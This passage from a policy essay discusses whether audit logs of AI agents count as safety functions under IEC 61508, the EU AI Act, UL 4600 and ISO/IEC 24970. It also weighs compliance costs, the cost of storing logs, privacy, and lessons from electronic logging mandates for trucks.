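Under IEC 61508, the functional safety standard, an audit log can be part of a safety function but isn't one by itself, because recording a wrong cancellation doesn't bring the bookings to a safe state. For example, a program could read the log and pause the airline's agent at the 20th cancellation in an hour. This safety function has a hazard, a trigger and an action, and the log is its sensor. The engineers then have to consider what happens if the sensor fails. If the log stops receiving entries, the program counts no cancellations and lets the agent continue, so it should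 also pause the agent when entries stop.

An undo mechanism can qualify as a safety function if its designers specify its trigger and deadline. "Staff can restore backups" specifies neither. "If an agent deletes a live database, restore it within ten minutes of the alarm" specifies both, but the designers would still have to show that ten minutes without the database does no serious harm. A person can be part of a safety function if the engineers can justify how quickly and reliably they expect that person to respond.

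Few undo mechanisms would easily meet the standard's numerical targets. For a function needed no more than once a year, even the lowest grade allows failure at most one time in ten. In the earlier example, the airline needed its undo mechanism ten times a month, and the mechanism failed to fix 46% of mistakes.

The AI Act uses the phrase "safety function" differently. Under the 2026 amendment, a component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. This definition helps determine whether an AI system is high-risk, but it doesn't specify how well the component must work. An AI reviewer intended to stop a robot from hitting people could meet the definition even if it missed half the dangerous movements.

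UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, requires a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. The company must also choose measurements that would expose a false claim in that argument, and keep checking them after launch. Under a similar rule, the airline might claim that its agent cancels a paid booking by mistake less than once in 10,000 changes. If the log then showed five such cancellations in 10,000 changes, the airline would have to correct the agent or withdraw the claim. UL 4600 sets no pass mark, so a company can still choose claims that are too easy to meet.

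The draft standard ISO/IEC 24970 deals directly with logging in AI systems. It sets out common capabilities and requirements for logging events, and a model of the information to record. Companies are meant to use it with a risk management system, which should determine which events matter. A standard like this could help companies avoid the mistake in BAUER GROUP's list, but it would not enable anyone to undo an action.

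### The case that compulsory recording is overhead

*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act overburdens high-risk systems and that the 2026 changes mostly postponed its deadlines. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a Commission estimate that compliance will cost between €23,850 and €40,400 for certain high-risk systems. That estimate covers far more than logging, but a log that saved €1,800 a month, as the airline's did while a clerk read it, would recover the whole amount in about 13 to 22 months.

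Logs cost far less to store than to read, which gives companies a reason to store them without reading them. The coding logs in the TRAIL benchmark averaged more than 600,000 tokens, or about 2.4 megabytes of text. A company that ran 1,000 such sessions a month and kept the logs for six months would need about 14 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Copies of whole databases take up much more space, but the Act doesn't require those.

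Hickman and Hanowski's study supports the complaint that unread records achieve little, and Knight Capital's 97 unread emails are a more expensive example. The AI Act partly addresses this complaint by requiring deployers to monitor their systems as well as keep logs. But a deployer could review its logs once a month and argue that this counts as monitoring, even if its agent could do serious harm in nine seconds.

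Privacy is a harder problem. LPE Project's *Labor Under Many Eyes* argues that the truck mandate led to much wider surveillance, because companies that had to buy logging devices could use the same equipment to watch their drivers in other ways. Agents' logs can contain customers' medical details or employees' private messages, and they must be kept for at least six months.

Airlines have reduced this problem by limiting who can identify a pilot in the flight data. US regulators generally do not use data from approved programmes to punish pilots, except for crimes or deliberate acts. A company could similarly let its analysts see what an agent did without seeing the customer's name. Hiding names works well for finding patterns, but not for every use of a record. The coaching that made truck drivers safer required a supervisor to watch a particular driver on video, so the benefit depended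 on the surveillance that critics object to.

The truck study best supports the worry that recording diverts effort from safety. Drivers improved on the measure that inspectors checked, but they appear to have driven more dangerously in other ways. Shortly before the mandate took effect, DiGiacomo (2017), testifying to Congress for an association of more than 8,000 small carriers, predicted that the devices would not significantly improve safety. Small carriers had an interest in avoiding the cost, but the crash figures have not disproved the prediction.

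Removing the logs would not solve this, because drivers could falsify their hours again. Scott and colleagues suggest making the hours rules more flexible, so that a driver who has waited half a day at a warehouse has less reason to speed afterwards. Regulators can also look at crashes alongside hours, which is how the researchers found the problem. An airline could do the same with its agent by checking a random sample of bookings against what passengers asked for, and judging the agent by the number of wrong bookings rather than the number of complete log entries.
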